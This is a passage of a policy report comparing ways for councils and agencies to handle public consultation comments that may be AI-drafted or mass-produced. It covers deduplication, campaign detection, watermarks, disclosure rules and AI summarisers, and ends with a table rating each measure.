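An agency can remove repeated sentences instead of repeated letters, which would keep any sentence that a commenter added to a form letter. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019) did this with US comments, treating two sentences as the same if they were more than 95% alike. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggests that agencies could post only the parts of form letters that differ. It also says any total an agency reports should include the copies. Texifter, a text-analysis company, quotes separate ACUS advice that the law doesn't require a person to read each identical comment.

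Grouping does less for complaints, since each copy may concern a different flat.

### Letters that AI has varied

Text matching finds no copies when a chatbot writes each supporter a different letter. "Damp fungus covers the wall where I sleep" makes much the same complaint as the earlier sentences about mould but shares no fragment with them. *DOCKET* warns that MinHash misses this kind of rewording, so a campaign can look smaller than it is.

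In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested ways to detect coordinated campaigns. They added invented campaigns to real messages from public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Each campaign used 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model. Matching identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once each channel had its own wording. Looking for channels that posted at the same moment worked until the campaign spread its posts over six hours.

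Software that compares meaning did much better. When each campaign channel pushed its message four times a day, at least 87% of the channels the software ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign, even if half the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When each pushed one vaguer message a day, at most about 10% of the top-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. Catching most of the quietest campaign's channels also meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the real ones, including 27% of those aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones, though there were only eight Israeli channels.

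A person who comments on a bypass usually writes once, so an office has even less evidence than the researchers had for a quiet channel. Widespread chatbot use could make this worse. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote everything. Its ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, and no method could find the campaign. If most residents start using chatbots, 400 neighbours writing independently may look like one sender.

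### Grouping by argument

Software that compares meaning is more useful for organising the reading than for catching campaigns. It splits each letter into claims and groups those with similar meanings. In a consultation on a bypass, it would group "lorries will pass the school gate" with "my daughter walks to school along that road". Staff read several letters from the group and answer the safety point once. It then matters much less whether 50 or 5,000 letters made the point, or who drafted them.

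*DOCKET* extracted 13.6 million claims this way and linked them to the parts of the rules they addressed. Human annotators checked 50 results from each of eleven steps and agreed with the AI about 95% of the time. Caputo proposes that agencies organise their published answers around such groups and disclose how much weight they give each kind of comment.

The groups depend on which model sorts the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. All four correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93–96% of the time. But with the same prompts, GPT-5.4 found an average of 237 themes and Mistral Medium found 137. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 expert-written themes hid the disagreement without resolving it. A human reader who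 looked closely at 40 comments often came up with interpretations that none of the models had offered.

Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people review the comments for which the models' results differ. Staff also need to read the claims that fit no group, such as the engineer's report of the sticking valve.

### Why a total is not a vote

Until September 2026, people who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, could say how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this in July. They picked a federal land notice with 310 comments, submitted one more and entered 999,999, the highest number the form accepted. By the next day, the total was over a million.

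The original post, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), disputed news reports of about 500,000 comments on a White House plan to change the rules for federal grants. The site still shows 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and relabelled the count on 10 September, but did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad then checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules. For most, the numbers of comments received and posted were close, but an airworthiness order for one Airbus model showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. They can't prove that anyone inflated the count. Some gaps are legitimate, since the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of copies.

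An AI-text detector could not have caught the inflated numbers, because they did not depend on fake letters. A reader of the July post, who had audited bulk uploads from 2005 to 2020, argued for keeping them but limiting them to identified organisations. In that audit, every inflated number came from outside the legitimate groups. If organisations can't upload in bulk, they will ask each supporter to file separately, which is harder for supporters and messier for staff.

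Even an accurate total only measures who was motivated to write. Suppose 60% of a town's 100,000 adults favour a bypass and the rest oppose it. If 0.5% of supporters and 2% of opponents respond, the council gets 300 replies in favour and 800 against. It then reports that 73% are opposed when the true figure is 40%, even though every reply is genuine.

Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, told Stat News (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026) that no administration lets comment totals affect its final decisions. The close South Coast vote gives reason to doubt that this is true of local boards. An office that publishes percentages could at least note beside them that the respondents were self-selected.

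### Surveys and randomly chosen panels

If the council wants to know what the town thinks, it can ask a random sample of residents. If 60% of the town holds a view, a survey with 1,000 answers should usually come within about 3 percentage points of that figure. A firm that invents 400 residents can't add their answers, because the council chooses whom to ask.

If only a fifth of the people surveyed answer, the keenest may again be overrepresented. Second-language speakers and people who can't use a phone easily drop out unless the council offers translations and other ways to reply. A survey also covers only the council's questions, so it won't turn up problems the council didn't ask about, such as the sticking valve.

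A randomly chosen panel takes longer. The council invites people by lottery, picks perhaps 100 who match the town by age, sex and district, and pays them to spend several days hearing evidence and writing recommendations. The panel is too small to measure public opinion well, but it can provide a considered view from people who would never have written in.

Panels can favour confident speakers. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that such forums often favour formal reasoning, and suggests using AI to turn personal stories into structured arguments. Screening with a detector would penalise people for this kind of help.

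### Asking people to disclose AI use

Some planning bodies have tried rules about AI use instead of detection software. PEDW, which decides planning appeals in Wales, published *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* in June 2026. People must cite the original source of any information and declare any edits to images or video, but they aren't asked to declare that AI wrote their text. PEDW also asks them to avoid "lengthy generic AI content" and warns that they may have to pay other people's costs if their evidence is inaccurate.

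That approach targets errors and padding, which do cause problems, but the warning about costs may deter a neighbour with one honest point about drainage.

In England, the Planning Advisory Service (PAS) wrote its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* for chatbots. A chatbot that follows them will not invent policies or case law, and will add a footer that begins "This response was assisted by AI". PAS also recommends 800–1,000 words for a comment on a planning application, which could turn a neighbour's three sentences about drainage into two pages. The footer appears only if AI companies choose to follow the guidelines, and anyone can delete it.

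Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* requires applicants and their agents to state whether generative AI created or materially altered any part of the application, and which documents it affected. Grammar and spelling checkers are exempt. The rule doesn't cover objectors, who usually don't have professional help. Disclosure suits applicants better than objectors, because a professional has to be able to defend the evidence.

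I found no study that tested whether officials treat people worse for disclosing AI use, but the risk is clear. Suppose a consultation has a box for declaring AI help. A firm sends 300 forged replies and leaves the box unticked on all of them. Of 200 real people who used a chatbot, 100 tick it. If the council gives ticked replies less weight, it penalises 100 honest people and no forgers, and fewer people will tick the box next time.

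A council that only wants to know how common AI use is can estimate it from the whole pool of letters. If it asks senders to tick a box disclosing AI use, it can hide the answer from the officer who decides the case. It can instead ask whether the sender stands by the letter, as suggested earlier, which doesn't penalize anyone for disclosing AI use.

### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a chatbot leaves in its own text. In a simple version, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the chatbot chooses more often from the half marked "green". Anyone who has the rule can count the green words. A 200-word letter by a person should contain about 100. If a chatbot's letter contains 140, a person would reach that count by chance about once in 100 million letters. At the same rate, a 50-word chatbot letter would contain 35 green words,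 which a person would reach by chance about once in 300 letters.

The odds that a watermark check wrongly flags someone don't depend on writing style, so using plain English or numbered paragraphs wouldn't raise a person's risk. A watermark would therefore be much fairer than a detector on false flags.

Few AI tools watermark their text. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. That year, OpenAI said it had built a text watermark but was holding it back, partly because it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. People who run a downloaded model can usually switch a watermark off, and rewording the text with another tool can remove it. A letter without a watermark could therefore come from a person, a chatbot that doesn't add one, or someone who used AI and disabled or removed the watermark.

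A watermark shows only that a particular tool produced the wording. If Gemini drafts the cleaner's letter, the watermark will be correct, but it can't show whether she agrees with the letter, and neither can a detector's correct flag. The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. Spell-checked text might therefore not be marked, but translated text probably would be.

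A provenance mark is a signed record attached to a file, showing which camera or program made it and how it was edited afterwards. The main standard is C2PA, and OpenAI and Adobe attach such records to AI-generated images. These records could help a council judge a photo of mould, but screenshots and many messaging apps remove them, so an ordinary photo often has none. Text typed into a web form carries no such record.

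### Forms, length limits and citation checks

A form with specific questions makes prose matter less. A repairs form can ask which room is damp, since when, and whether a young child sleeps there. The woman with aphasia can answer those questions without her device composing a sentence, and a second-language writer doesn't need to get the tone right.

Caputo would go further and have an AI interface help people say how a rule affects them, what they dispute and what evidence they have. He accepts that this could force varied concerns into approved categories, and suggests keeping a free-text option. A campaign's supporters also need that option because their shared letter may not fit the categories.

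Length limits reduce padding without anyone having to guess who wrote it. Regulations.gov limits its text box to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) but accepts up to 20 attachments, according to Research!America's *OMB Public Comment FAQ* (2026). An office could promise to read everything in the box and open attachments only when that text gives a reason to. The limit has to apply to each person rather than each message, because otherwise the man who sent 500 emails would send more. Someone with a complicated case may need an exception or a phone call.

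Software can also look up each cited case in a legal database. If a case isn't found, a chatbot may have invented it or the writer may have mistyped the year, so staff should ignore the citation and keep reading. Rejecting letters for a bad citation would punish people without lawyers, who are the most likely to have copied one.

### AI that summarises the responses

UK public bodies already use AI to read consultation responses. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) describes a ministry pilot in which AI groups and summarises comments on local development plans. Highways Magazine reports that a Department for Transport tool has processed 200,000 responses containing over 8 million words. Those responses average about 40 words each, which is too short for most commercial detectors to score.

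The department checked for bias in its own evaluation of the model. Computer Weekly quotes its warning that a model may do worse on responses "written in poor English" or containing slang. Highways Magazine reports that the department found no systematic differences in accuracy across the demographic groups it observed. That is reassuring, but it covers only the groups the department has data on.

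Priest's rewritten complaints, described earlier, tested style more directly, but for remedies rather than summaries. Complaints rewritten to sound older, college-educated or better off got slightly more generous results. The gaps in how often complaints received money were all under half a percentage point. Rewriting every complaint into one plain style beforehand cut one model's education gap by 94%, but reversed two of the gaps in another system. An office that standardises letters to be fair therefore has to test the effect on its own system. The AI rewrites may also be tidier than what people with little schooling write.

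When models summarise submissions, unusual opinions may be at more risk than unusual prose. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people marked whether their own opinions were minority views, and models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented the minority opinions less well. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the same worry about speakers whom debate summaries omit.

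Asking a chatbot to predict objections is no substitute for reading the actual comments. *DOCKET* found that only 18–30% of the feedback that models generated on proposed rules matched what real commenters had said. For most models, agreement was lowest with labour unions.

An office can test a summariser before relying on it. It could write 50 letters that make the same rare point, half in fluent English and half in the kind of English real learners write, mix them into old responses, and count how many of each kind the tool files correctly. A person should also continue to read a random sample of responses, plus any the tool can't place.

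That safeguard may weaken as the tools spread. The UK government says Consult, its tool for sorting responses into themes, will handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they will still check the themes and the sorting. It plans to roll the tool out across government in 2027 (UK government, *Consult*, 2026). When Nesta, a charity, asked members of the public about Consult, most thought human oversight was crucial, with more checking on sensitive and local issues. ACUS is studying how US agencies process comments, including with AI, but won't vote on recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028 (Yale Journal on Regulation, *ACUS Update*, 2026).

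Transport for London (TfL) tells people about its trials. It promises in its *AI Public Disclosure Statement* to remove names and contact details before any AI tool processes a response. That prevents bias based on a foreign-sounding name, but the wording can still reveal the writer's background.

### The alternatives compared

The first four columns of ratings show how much each measure helps with a particular problem. The last three show the risk that it shuts out or disadvantages people in a particular group. "Template users" means people who send form letters or short, formulaic messages. The ratings are judgements, because hardly anyone has measured these effects. The first row is for comparison.

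| Measure | Borrowed names | One sender posing as many | Volume and length | Machine drafting | Second-language writers | Disabled writers | Template users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector, flagged letters discarded | little | little | little | mostly | high | high | some |
| Email confirmation | partly | little | no | no | low | low | some |
| CAPTCHA | no | little | no | no | low | high | low |
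| Phone code | little | partly | no | no | some | some | some |
| Address validation | little | partly | no | no | some | low | low |
| Blocking by internet address | no | partly | partly | no | some | some | some |
| Digital identity | mostly | mostly | no | no | high | some | some |
| Anonymous personhood credential | mostly | mostly | no | no | some | some | some |
| Fee | partly | partly | partly | no | some | some | high |
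| Attendance in person | mostly | mostly | mostly | no | high | high | high |
| Checking sending addresses and times | partly | partly | no | no | low | low | some |
| Grouping copies | no | partly | mostly, for copies | no | low | low | some |
| Grouping by argument | no | no | mostly | no | some | some | low |
| Survey or random panel, for gauging opinion | mostly | mostly | no | no | some | some | low |
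| Disclosure of AI use | no | no | no | honest users only | some | some | low |
| Watermark check | no | little | no | partly | some | some | low |
| Structured form with free text | no | no | partly | no | low | low | low |
| Length limit per person | no | no | mostly | no | low | some | low |
| Citation check, ignoring bad citations | no | no | partly | no | low | low | low |
| AI summary with human sampling | no | no | mostly | no | some | some | low |
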